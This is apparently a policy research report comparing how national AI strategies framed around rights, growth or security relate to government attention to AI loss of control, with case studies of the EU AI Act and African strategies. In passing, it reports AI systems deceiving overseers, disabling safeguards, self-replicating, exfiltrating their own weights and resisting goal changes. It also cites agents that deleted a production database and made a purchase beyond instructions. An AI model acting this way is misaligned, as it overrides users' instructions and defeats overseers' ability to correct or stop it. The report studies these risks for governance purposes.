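# Does the framing of a national AI strategy predict attention to loss of control?

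## National AI strategies, their framings, and loss of control

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out which AI research the state will fund, where it wants companies and public bodies to use AI, and what rules it plans to make. Governments began publishing these strategies in 2017, and most major economies now have one. Some governments present AI policy mainly as a way to protect people's rights, others as a route to economic growth, and others as a matter of national security.

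Over the same years, the old worry that people might lose control of very capable AI systems has entered law and diplomacy. Searches for this reference found no study that directly tests whether the way a government justifies its AI strategy predicts how seriously it later takes that worry. The evidence therefore has to come from research done for other purposes, such as counts of themes in strategy texts and comparisons between countries, and from the record of governments that changed course.

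### What counts as a national AI strategy

Following Faveri and Bhasin (2026), *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, this report counts a document as a national AI strategy if it is strictly about AI and covers the entire country. The document's title doesn't matter, so "action plans" and "policy frameworks" can qualify. A general digital strategy with a chapter on AI does not qualify, and neither does a plan for one part of the state, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service.

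Accounts of national AI strategies usually start with Canada. The University of Waterloo's *Canada funds $125 million pan-Canadian artificial intelligence strategy*, a notice dated 22 March 2017, describes funding for research and talent that would "cement Canada's position as a world leader in AI". *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, by CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that led the programme, calls it the first national AI strategy in the world. CIFAR has an interest in that claim, but Faveri and Bhasin report that the view is widespread. China and Finland published their own strategies within the year. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page, a second phase shifted from training researchers to helping businesses develop and use AI.

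Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 states and counted 49 with a national AI strategy at the end of 2020, 68 at the end of 2022 and 95 at the end of 2025. Another 30 were writing one. Many of the early adopters are now on a second version, and these give more space to computing power, control over data and safety frameworks than the first versions did.

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) used a looser test in its study of China, the United States, France and Germany. It included anything a government had officially labelled an AI strategy, provided it contained some policy measures. That let in a speech by President Macron and the US Department of Defense's own AI strategy. Bareis and Katzenbach included such texts because they regard them as a "hybrid of policy and discourse", in which governments hand out money and set rules while also telling the public what future to expect.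 The strict test excludes the defence document, and with it much of what a government thinks about AI and security. Faveri and Bhasin suspect that this partly explains why national security appears less often in their material than one might expect. A country whose national strategy is all about growth may have a well-developed security doctrine for AI in another ministry's documents.

### Framing: what problem is the policy for?

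Framing here means the way a document defines what AI is for and what problem policy must solve. The most useful tool for identifying it comes from the policy theorist Carol Bacchi, whose *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* (2012) starts from the premise that what someone proposes to do about a thing reveals what they think needs to change. For example, a policy that recommends training courses to improve women's chances of promotion implies that a lack of training holds women back. The analyst therefore works backwards from the proposed solution to the problem it presupposes, then asks five further questions: what assumptions underlie that picture of the problem, how it came about, what it leaves out, what effects it has, and how people have spread, defended or challenged it.

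The question about omissions matters most for loss of control. A strategy that represents the problem as slow uptake of AI by small firms can be long, detailed and competent without addressing what to do if a system cannot be stopped, because that issue is not part of the problem as stated. Bacchi's question about effects makes such an omission somewhat predictable, because she holds that a problem representation limits what people can treat as relevant, and so affects "what gets done or not done".

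She would probably not endorse everything later researchers have done with the idea. She studies unexamined assumptions and explicitly excludes "strategic framing", the deliberate choice of a selling point, such as when a minister puts "growth" on the cover because voters like the word. The broader sense used here covers both, because readers usually cannot tell them apart from the document alone.

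Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, applied parts of Bacchi's approach to the United States, the European Union and China. Their subject was narrower than AI as a whole, namely systems to which officials hand over all or part of a decision. They concluded that American policy represents the problem as an "innovation gap", European policy as a "trust deficit" and Chinese policy as a "stability risk". These correspond fairly well to growth, rights and security, and the official language that they collected gives a feel for each:

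- **Rights-centred framing** presents AI policy mainly as protecting people's rights, safety and trust. The EU's AI Act, which is a law and not a strategy, promises in its first article "a high level of protection of health, safety, and fundamental rights".
- **Growth-centred framing** presents it mainly as raising productivity, investment, adoption or development. The British government's 2025 blueprint set out to "turbocharge AI".
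- **Security-centred framing** presents it mainly as protecting the state or society from threats, or as prevailing over rivals. China's leadership works under a doctrine of "holistic" national security, which stretches the word to cover political, cultural and social stability.

Almost every document combines several framings. The first article of the AI Act mentions the internal market and the uptake of AI before rights. China's 2017 plan promises economic growth and better social services along with stronger national security. Bareis and Katzenbach found that all four countries they studied gave nearly the same account, in which AI is inevitable and disruptive, rivals are already moving and leaders must act. The countries differed only over the kind of society that AI should bring about. Faveri and Bhasin's coding shows economic aims in most strategies, with rights or security goals beside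 them in a minority. Mark and Morison argue that since 2024 all three powers have been loosening their rules in favour of innovation, whatever problem they say they are solving. Calling a strategy "rights-centred" is therefore a judgement about emphasis, and careful readers may disagree about it.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, traces the concern back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It also reports that experts disagree deeply about the risk. Some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. Based on the experiments they reviewed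 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged the risk "weakly plausible".

Official definitions differ mainly in how severe a loss of control must be to count. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help AI developers comply with the AI Act. It describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, illustrate how much such definitions can differ with the case of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software on its own) that wiped a company's production database after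 its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European wording covers this case, but the safety report's definition does not, because the user easily regained control. Stix and colleagues also complained that the report's previous edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly would count as loss of control. The 2026 definition explicitly includes them.

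A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, defines loss of control too broadly. Its definition covers a system that merely "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, as a good deal of ordinary software does. This complicates comparisons between governments, because one that uses a broad definition can appear attentive to loss of control when it is concerned with unreliable products.

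*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that total control was always an illusion and that societies lose partial control of things all the time. In its account, what matters is whether the surrounding institutions can absorb a failure, reset and rebuild. This fairly corrects any view that control is either complete or gone. It also means a government might reduce the danger through resilience, with backups and the ability to run essential services without AI, and never try to constrain the AI systems themselves.

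#### Active and passive forms

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it, disabling a safeguard or copying itself to another computer. In the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, which can happen without any system resisting them. Uuk and colleagues explain that organisations hand over important decisions because they have come to trust the results or because competitors are doing the same, and the decisions then grow so complex or opaque that nobody can usefully intervene. For example, an official in a benefits office might still sign every decision that the software drafts, but have neither the time nor the information to refuse one.

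Sources classify the passive form differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes both forms in its definition of loss of control, and adds a slow version in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active form in its chapter on loss of control and discusses related concerns under human autonomy. Searching national strategies for the phrase "loss of control" could therefore miss relevant measures, because a strategy that requires human review of automated decisions helps address the passive form but may never use the phrase.

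#### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to sort loss of control scenarios by severity. They read 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used that estimate as a stand-in for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

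*Deviation* covers events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of what makes an event nationally significant. Examples include the wiped database and a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. *Bounded* loss of control means great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports nearly stop working, and people eventually take the systems offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category. *Strict* loss of control is total and permanent, and all four scenarios in this category end in human extinction.

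Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control proper, because none of the concrete scenarios was that mild, though they say some such events may be early warnings of worse ones. The vocabulary is useful, but it is not backed by measurement.

The scheme uses the same dollar figure as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the two cannot vary independently, and it has no category for a mild failure that nobody can stop. The researchers also left out gradual human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, so the degrees are of little use for describing passive loss of control.

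#### What loss of control is not

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse from malfunctions and lists reliability failures and loss of control as different kinds of malfunction. Ordinary reliability failures include invented facts, faulty code and bad medical advice. They can do real damage, but someone can still correct the system or switch it off.

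These categories sometimes overlap. The report points out that a person might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, in which case misuse would lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues add that a technical fault could cause loss of control in a system with wide enough access, even if the system were not "misaligned" (pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Control and alignment are also separate. Uuk and colleagues observe that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that sufficient safeguards might also control a misaligned one. A government can therefore work on loss of control without waiting for a solution to alignment.

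The distinction between loss of control and misuse matters most when comparing governments. Catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, can come from loss of control or from other causes, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. A government may spend heavily to prevent such an attack while doing nothing about loss of control.

### A scale for attention

The scale below roughly compares how far governments have gone on loss of control. It was devised for this reference, and no government or research body uses it. The European code of practice, the example for the top level, is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but the AI Act behind it obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Commission as naming loss of control among those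 risks. The example for the bottom level is Canada's 2017 strategy. DataGovHub's *Canada AI Strategy* lists its main goals.

| Level | What the government has done about loss of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Canada's 2017 strategy: the goals that DataGovHub lists concern researchers, institutes and thought leadership |
| 1 | Mentioned it | The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Stix and colleagues cite |
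| 2 | Made it a named priority or part of a mandate | The research agenda from a 2026 meeting that Singapore organised, in which Bengio and colleagues list loss of control among the priority areas |
| 3 | Funded work on it | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces |
| 4 | Imposed a binding duty or exercised an emergency plan | The EU's AI Act |

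California is a US state, included only because it is such a clear example. The Singapore agenda is a borderline case because it records what experts agreed at a government's invitation and is not a policy document. The body at level 3 is an AI safety institute, a state-backed technical organisation that tests advanced AI models.

The steps are in order but not equal in size, so averaging them would make little sense. They also record the kind of commitment a government has made, not its quality, so a law that nobody enforces still scores 4. A zero in 2017, when the first strategies were appearing, is much weaker evidence about a government than a zero in 2026. Framing comes from the strategy, but the attention level has to come from everything the government does, including its budgets, laws and exercises. If both came from the same document, a link between them might show only that the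 document was internally consistent.

### What "predict" could mean

In its weakest sense, "predict" means correlation across countries. Framing predicts attention if someone who knows only a country's framing can guess its attention level better than someone who knows nothing about the country. For example, framing would predict attention if rights-centred governments reached level 3 or 4 more often than growth-centred ones, whatever the reason. The correlation might come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both framing and attention. For instance, being home to a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) might lead a country's government both to talk about AI differently and to worry about it more.

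In a more demanding sense, framing predicts attention to loss of control if a government's attention changes when its framing does. Comparing a country with itself over time holds constant much of what differs between countries, such as legal tradition and size. It does not account for other changes over the same period, such as a new government, which often accompanies a new framing, or more capable AI systems.

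In the strongest sense of "predict", framing causes attention, meaning that the same government in the same circumstances would have paid more or less attention to loss of control if it had framed its strategy differently. Nobody can observe this directly, but the framing must at least come before the attention, since alarm about AI could also lead a government to rewrite its strategy in the language of security. Faveri and Bhasin make a related point about strategies that grow more alike. Without a clear timeline, an analyst may attribute the similarity to governments influencing each other when it was only a coincidence or the result of several governments reacting separately at the same time.

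A causal claim must also account for adaptability, meaning how readily a government working under a given framing takes up a risk it did not foresee in its strategy. A strategy that does not mention loss of control may still lead to laws, institutes or ways of thinking that make it easy or hard for the government to address that risk later.

Four views of the matter compete:

- A focus on rights leads to engagement, because a state that already obliges companies to protect people from AI has the laws and the reflexes to extend that protection to loss of control.
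- A focus on growth crowds the risk out, because it makes caution look like a cost and leaves officials with no reason to raise the subject.
- A focus on security makes room for the risk, because security institutions are used to planning for rare and extreme events.
- Framing is a by-product, and both the language of a strategy and the attention that follows come from other causes, such as a country's AI industry, its institutions or its allies.

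## The case that a focus on rights leads to engagement

A government that sees harm to people as the main problem with AI will want someone held responsible for that harm. It will tend to impose legal duties on the companies that make and use AI, require human oversight of important systems, and set up regulators who can demand documents and take products off the market. The argument is that these measures can be adapted to new dangers, even if they don't mention loss of control. When a new danger appears, officials can add it to the list of things companies already have to check, which is much easier than getting a first AI law through a parliament.

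On this view, weak evidence need not prevent engagement either. Mark and Morison connect the EU's rules on AI with the precautionary principle, which entered EU law through the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and under which policymakers should be cautious even when the science is unclear. The science on loss of control is unclear, but Uuk and colleagues argue that, when the possible harm is catastrophic, even "weakly plausible" evidence calls for "structured evidence-seeking, not dismissal". A precautionary government can at least make companies look for the danger, while one that regulates only proven harms would have little basis for acting.

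The European Union is the natural test because it is the best-known rights-centred regulator and has imposed a binding duty. However, it is not a country, and its member states' own AI strategies differ in emphasis even though the AI Act binds them all. It is also a single case, so it can show how a focus on rights might lead to engagement but not how often it does.

### How loss of control entered the AI Act

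The Commission's first AI strategy, published in April 2018, did not focus especially on rights. It aimed to raise investment and uptake, prepare people for changes in work, and provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. The legal side then grew. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission put human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Commission's white paper followed in 2020, and Mark and Morison quote its warning that AI "can also do harm".

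The harms in question came mostly from particular uses of AI. The draft AI Act of April 2021 accordingly sorted systems by their intended purpose, so that software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. A general-purpose model, which can write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, has no single intended purpose. The draft had no rules for such models, as a commentary on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the final Act, confirms. The commentary links the later addition of these rules to the rapid spread of generative AI.

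The draft did contain a rule on human oversight, which became Article 14 of the Act. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interrupting them with a "stop" button or something similar. The people overseeing a system must also be aware that they may come to rely too much on its output. These requirements help guard against passive loss of control, such as an official signing whatever the software drafts. They help much less with active loss of control, because they assume that the system will stop when someone presses the button.

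Member governments were already discussing general-purpose AI when ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The negotiating position that the Council adopted a week later would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, once the Commission had worked out how. Parliament's position of June 2023 went further by giving the makers of "foundation models" their own duties, including a duty to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Neither position made loss of control a separate category. Mark and Morison recount that France, Germany and Italy tried to lighten the burden on industry late in the negotiations.

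The final Act of 2024 has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and whose harms could spread widely. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Recital 114*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's text, says the evaluations should happen especially before a model first goes on the market, and should include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

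Article 55 does not mention loss of control. The closest reference is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but imposes no duties. In the European Commission's online text, *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. It correctly attributes the list to "international approaches". The phrase about control is almost identical to one in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the wording on self-replication follows a code of conduct that the G7 had published a few days earlier. The EU took part in both processes, but it seems to have taken the idea of loss of control from AI safety diplomacy rather than from its own thinking about rights.

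### What the Code of Practice requires

The duty became specific only in July 2025, with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its safety and security chapter makes loss of control one of four "specified" systemic risks. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code lists several possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, resistance to goal changes, and power-seeking.

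These rules affect few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 computing operations. All frontier models available in July 2025 met this threshold, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

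A company that signs the Code has to do the following about loss of control:

1. It writes a safety framework that sorts the risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which its model has not yet reached. The framework outlines the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission, receives an unredacted copy.
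2. It writes scenarios in which people could lose control of the model. It may not skip this step because it considers the danger remote, since all four specified risks are compulsory.
3. It tests the model, using methods at least as good as the state of the art and leaving room for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
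4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests have missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead. Where necessary, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model.
5. It sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to justify the decision and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.
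6. It keeps monitoring the model after release, normally with help from independent evaluators, who get access to a version with the fewest safeguards.
7. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office. It has two days if its model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, which includes violations of fundamental rights.

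Parts of the Code are surprisingly specific about AI systems that work against their developers. It counts AI models among possible "insider threats", so a company has to protect the files that make up a model from the model itself as well as from spies. If a model copied those files out of secure storage, the five-day deadline would apply. But the Code sets no deadline for loss of control itself. If a model deceived its overseers for a month without causing a breach or any other listed harm, no deadline would apply, although the company might have to update its report.

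The larger weakness is in the fourth step, because the company defines its own tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question that decision, but it needs people who understand the tests. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit. Their statement was published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. They complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments, and pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which "does not even have regulation to enforce", had been more successful at recruiting leading experts. The EU therefore ranks above the UK institute on the attention scale, but its own drafters believe it lacks some of the expertise needed to make the duty effective.

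Companies may have adapted to the Code. One AI developer's *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), dated a month after the Code, uses the same four categories, including loss of control. This is only one document, and including a risk in a framework doesn't mean the company can control it.

### Was it the rights framing?

The EU's record up to this point can also be read less favourably. A rights violation typically has a victim who can complain, such as an applicant whom a biased program rejected. These harms to individuals are already happening and are fairly easy to measure. Severe loss of control has no victims yet. On this reading, a rights-centred government will tend to write rules about uses of AI that already hurt people, as the Commission did in 2021, and will take up loss of control only when something else forces it to.

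Uuk and colleagues argue that loss of control may look less well supported by evidence than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable. They advise regulators not to hold both kinds of risk to the same standard of evidence, but they also warn against diverting resources from better-documented risks. A regulator that works mainly on discrimination could follow all of this advice in good faith and still do very little about loss of control.

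The order of events supports this objection. Loss of control had no category of its own in any of the EU's main AI proposals from 2018 until the negotiations over the final Act. The EU added it after ChatGPT's release, using borrowed wording. A law also need not centre on rights to impose such a duty. Stix and colleagues point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the federal bill by Hawley and Blumenthal also address loss of control and include obligations for developers, although Mark and Morison classify American policy as a response to an "innovation gap".

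Defenders of the view can reply that an event such as the release of ChatGPT does not produce a law by itself. Every government saw ChatGPT, but the EU was already considering a bill with risk categories, checks before products go on sale, incident reports and a system of supervision. Negotiators were able to add the most advanced models to that structure within about a year. As the argument predicts, the same has happened with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. The AI Act does not define them, but the European Commission takes the position that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, so no new law is necessary.

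The reply is persuasive but incomplete. It explains why European concern about loss of control led to a legal duty rather than just a declaration or a research programme, but not why the EU became concerned. The timing was also partly lucky. If the Act had passed in 2021, lawmakers would have had to reopen it to add these models.

It is also unclear whether the EU's useful regulatory tools came from concern for rights. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, treats preventing harm and protecting fundamental rights as separate aims of AI policy. It places "existential" risks under preventing harm, alongside ordinary product risks. The AI Act draws on both aims, but its risk assessments and checks before sale come from EU product-safety law, and the precautionary principle came from environmental law. Both are older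 than any AI strategy. The EU still counts as rights-centred here because the definition includes safety and trust. But a country with a strong tradition of human rights law and a weak one of product regulation might have had far fewer such tools to extend to AI.

### What the simplification drive left standing

If a commitment depends on a rights framing, it should weaken when that framing does, and since 2024 EU leaders have talked much more about competitiveness. CERRE names Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness as one reason the EU repositioned itself on AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment and, within days, withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Mark and Morison present this as evidence that investment was gaining priority over accountability.

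The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has 10. The number of commitments is a poor measure of how strict the Code is, because drafters can merge commitments without weakening them. The final text does include loss of control.

The most important change came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act in order to make it easier to comply with. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and it took effect on 27 July. It treats the two parts of the Act that matter for loss of control very differently:

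| Part of the AI Act | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14) | Postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Duties for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Left them unchanged |
| Codes of practice (Article 56) | Removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act |
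| The AI Office | Gave it wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model |

For some systems, the delay to Article 14 will last beyond the new dates. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates can generally stay there without meeting the requirements, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so the benefits office with the overworked official may have to wait until then for the Act's main protection against passive loss of control. The Commission may also limit the oversight rule for some products where other EU laws offer equivalent protection. The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

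The duties on frontier developers, by contrast, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine these companies began a year later, as planned. The change to codes of practice makes little practical difference, since companies can still rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate. But in explaining the change, the European Union confirms that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance. The binding duty is therefore the general one in Article 55, and the detailed steps on loss of control are only one accepted way to fulfill it. This still meets level 4 on the attention scale, but more narrowly than the Code's precise instructions suggest.

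The AI Office's new powers could matter for loss of control too. If a company makes both an AI agent and the model behind it, the office will usually supervise both. It can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But many of the duties these powers would enforce belong to the postponed rules on high-risk systems. The office's separate powers over models do not depend on those rules. By October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models.

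The Omnibus thus delayed much of the Act's protection for individuals but spared its rules on loss of control in frontier models. If a concern for rights had been sustaining the frontier rules, the two would probably have weakened together. There are more ordinary explanations for the difference, but they concern costs and timing rather than framing. The frontier rules affect a handful of mostly American companies and were already in force, while the postponed rules would have burdened thousands of European businesses.

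The Omnibus also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems whose makers have failed to take reasonable precautions against this. These are the present, individual harms that rights-centred governments are supposed to prioritise, and lawmakers dealt with them quickly in a law meant to reduce regulation. The episode supports both sides, because it shows that the EU can easily extend its AI regulation, but also that harms of this kind are the most likely to make it do so.

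### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a useful comparison with the EU's AI Act. As its title suggests, its framing is more purely rights-centred than that of the AI Act, which is also a law about the single market. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the convention in May 2024, the same month the EU gave the AI Act its final approval. The negotiators of both texts worked during the same years and saw the same advances in AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed the convention.

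The convention contains no duty specific to loss of control. Countries that join must have ways to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A government could read this to include loss of control, since a catastrophe would violate many rights at once, but the convention does not require this reading. It has no separate category for the most capable models, and no counterpart to the AI Office to tell developers which risks to test for. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and they have some choice about how to deal with private companies. The convention would score 0 on the attention scale, or 1 on a generous reading.

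The comparison is imperfect because a framework treaty is meant to be general, and this one had to suit governments with very different legal systems, including several from outside Europe. Even so, two rights-centred texts from the same years, backed by many of the same governments, treated loss of control quite differently. The text with product-safety rules, a regulator for advanced models and an explicit link to international work on AI safety was the one that led to a specific duty.

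## The case that a focus on growth crowds the risk out

The EU's negotiators were able to add frontier models to a bill that already placed duties on companies. A government that treats AI mainly as a source of growth often has no such bill and, on this view, little reason to want one. It measures its success by productivity, investment and the number of people using AI. Loss of control matters to it, if at all, because it might slow progress on these measures, and an official who raises the risk can seem to be arguing against the government's plan.

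If a focus on growth crowds the risk out, governments whose AI strategies centre on growth should score near the bottom of the attention scale and stay there even as AI systems become more capable.

### How growth might crowd out safety

The fullest account of the mechanism comes from research on Africa. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) begin with what they call the catch-up imperative. Many African governments hope that AI will let them "leapfrog" stages of development, much as mobile phones let people skip landlines. A government that mainly fears being late will see any delay as harmful, including one for safety testing. Iluobe and Selvan quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Governments of rich countries can have the same fear. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025)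 warns that Japan "cannot afford to fall behind".

A related argument is that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments turn to only after they have met more basic needs. A country short of nurses and electricity has good reasons not to assign its few technical experts to a distant and disputed danger. Iluobe and Selvan think this explains only part of the neglect. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already affecting African countries, so addressing them is hardly a luxury. They also argue that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly a product of politics.

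Their first objection to the luxury-good argument is weaker for loss of control than for the harms they list. Severe loss of control has not happened anywhere, and a low-income country can do little about a model that a company trains in California. The luxury-good argument is therefore strongest for loss of control. But it is about income, not framing. If it is correct, we should expect rich growth-centred governments to pay more attention to loss of control than poor ones do.

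The third mechanism is how governments judge their ministries. A draft of Japan's plan aimed to get half the population, and eventually 80%, using AI (TRT World, *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population*, 2025). The English translation of the final plan leaves out these figures but promises benchmarks. In a 2026 update to its national strategy, the Government of Singapore reports that over 73,000 public officers use its AI assistant every month, and it plans to help 10,000 smaller businesses adopt AI within three years. A target for being able to stop a system that misbehaves is much harder to set, because success means that nothing happens. Officials will probably put their effort into what their superiors count, but this is an inference from how governments write their plans, and no one has measured it for AI safety.

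Industry may also influence the agenda. Iluobe and Selvan cite Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), who found that large technology companies help determine which issues governments prioritise. Companies that sell AI benefit when governments hear mostly about its promise. However, their influence does not always work against safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, supported a meeting on AI safety research that Singapore organised in May 2026.

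### What Iluobe and Selvan found in Africa

Iluobe and Selvan used two sets of documents. One contains 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, by ten African governments and the African Union. The other contains the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, as available in mid-2026. They read every document in full and coded it by hand. They had considered using software to sort the texts by topic, but the texts were too few and varied too much in length, type and language.

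They coded the strategies on four dimensions:

- **Tone** is *enthusiastic* if the document presents AI as an opportunity, *instrumental* if it presents AI as a development tool that needs managing, and *cautious* if it presents AI as something that calls for restraint.
- **Development emphasis** is the extent to which the document presents AI as a way to transform the economy and modernise public services.
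- **Safety** is how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are.
- **Framework depth** is how specific the document is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

The speeches and statements were sorted into three "postures". Development Champions talk mainly about growth and pay little attention to risk. Governance Advocates put more weight on ethics and regulation. Strategic Balancers combine ambitious development goals with some substantive discussion of governance.

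Iluobe and Selvan also distinguish between *proximate* safety, which covers near-term harms such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, and *structural* safety, which covers longer-term risks. Structural safety includes both active loss of control, in which advanced systems could pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and passive loss of control, in which human oversight weakens. It also includes the concentration of power in a few companies or states, which is a different problem.

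The study found an emphasis on development everywhere. Nigeria links AI to its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Attention to safety varied much more. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal method for assessing risks, Kenya's treats job losses and the power of large platforms as governance problems, and Morocco went furthest in stressing the risks of advanced AI. But nearly all the safety discussion concerned near-term harms. Structural risks, including those from more capable frontier systems, were "largely absent" from both sets of documents.

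According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), about 13 African countries have introduced AI strategies or draft policies, through non-binding "soft law" meant to promote innovation and development. Reducing risk is one of the five main areas of the African Union's strategy, but the risks discussed mostly concern data protection, bias and discrimination.

Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can deliver, so the safety scores may overstate what governments will do. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some speeches because of translation problems, and they do not report whether a second person coded the documents independently. At least one score is hard to reconcile with their text. Ethiopia's strategy gets medium-high for safety, yet they group Ethiopia with the countries that focus much more on adoption. Ethiopia's speeches score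 low, which may reflect a real difference between what officials write and what the prime minister says, or a coding problem.

### Does enthusiasm predict neglect?

Iluobe and Selvan's published scores allow a rough test of the crowding-out view. The obvious predictor is development emphasis, but it cannot predict anything here because all 14 strategy documents score high on it, leaving no less growth-minded group for comparison.

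Tone does vary. Grouping the documents by tone and counting those that score medium-high or high for safety gives the following:

| Tone | Documents | Medium-high or high for safety |
|---|---|---|
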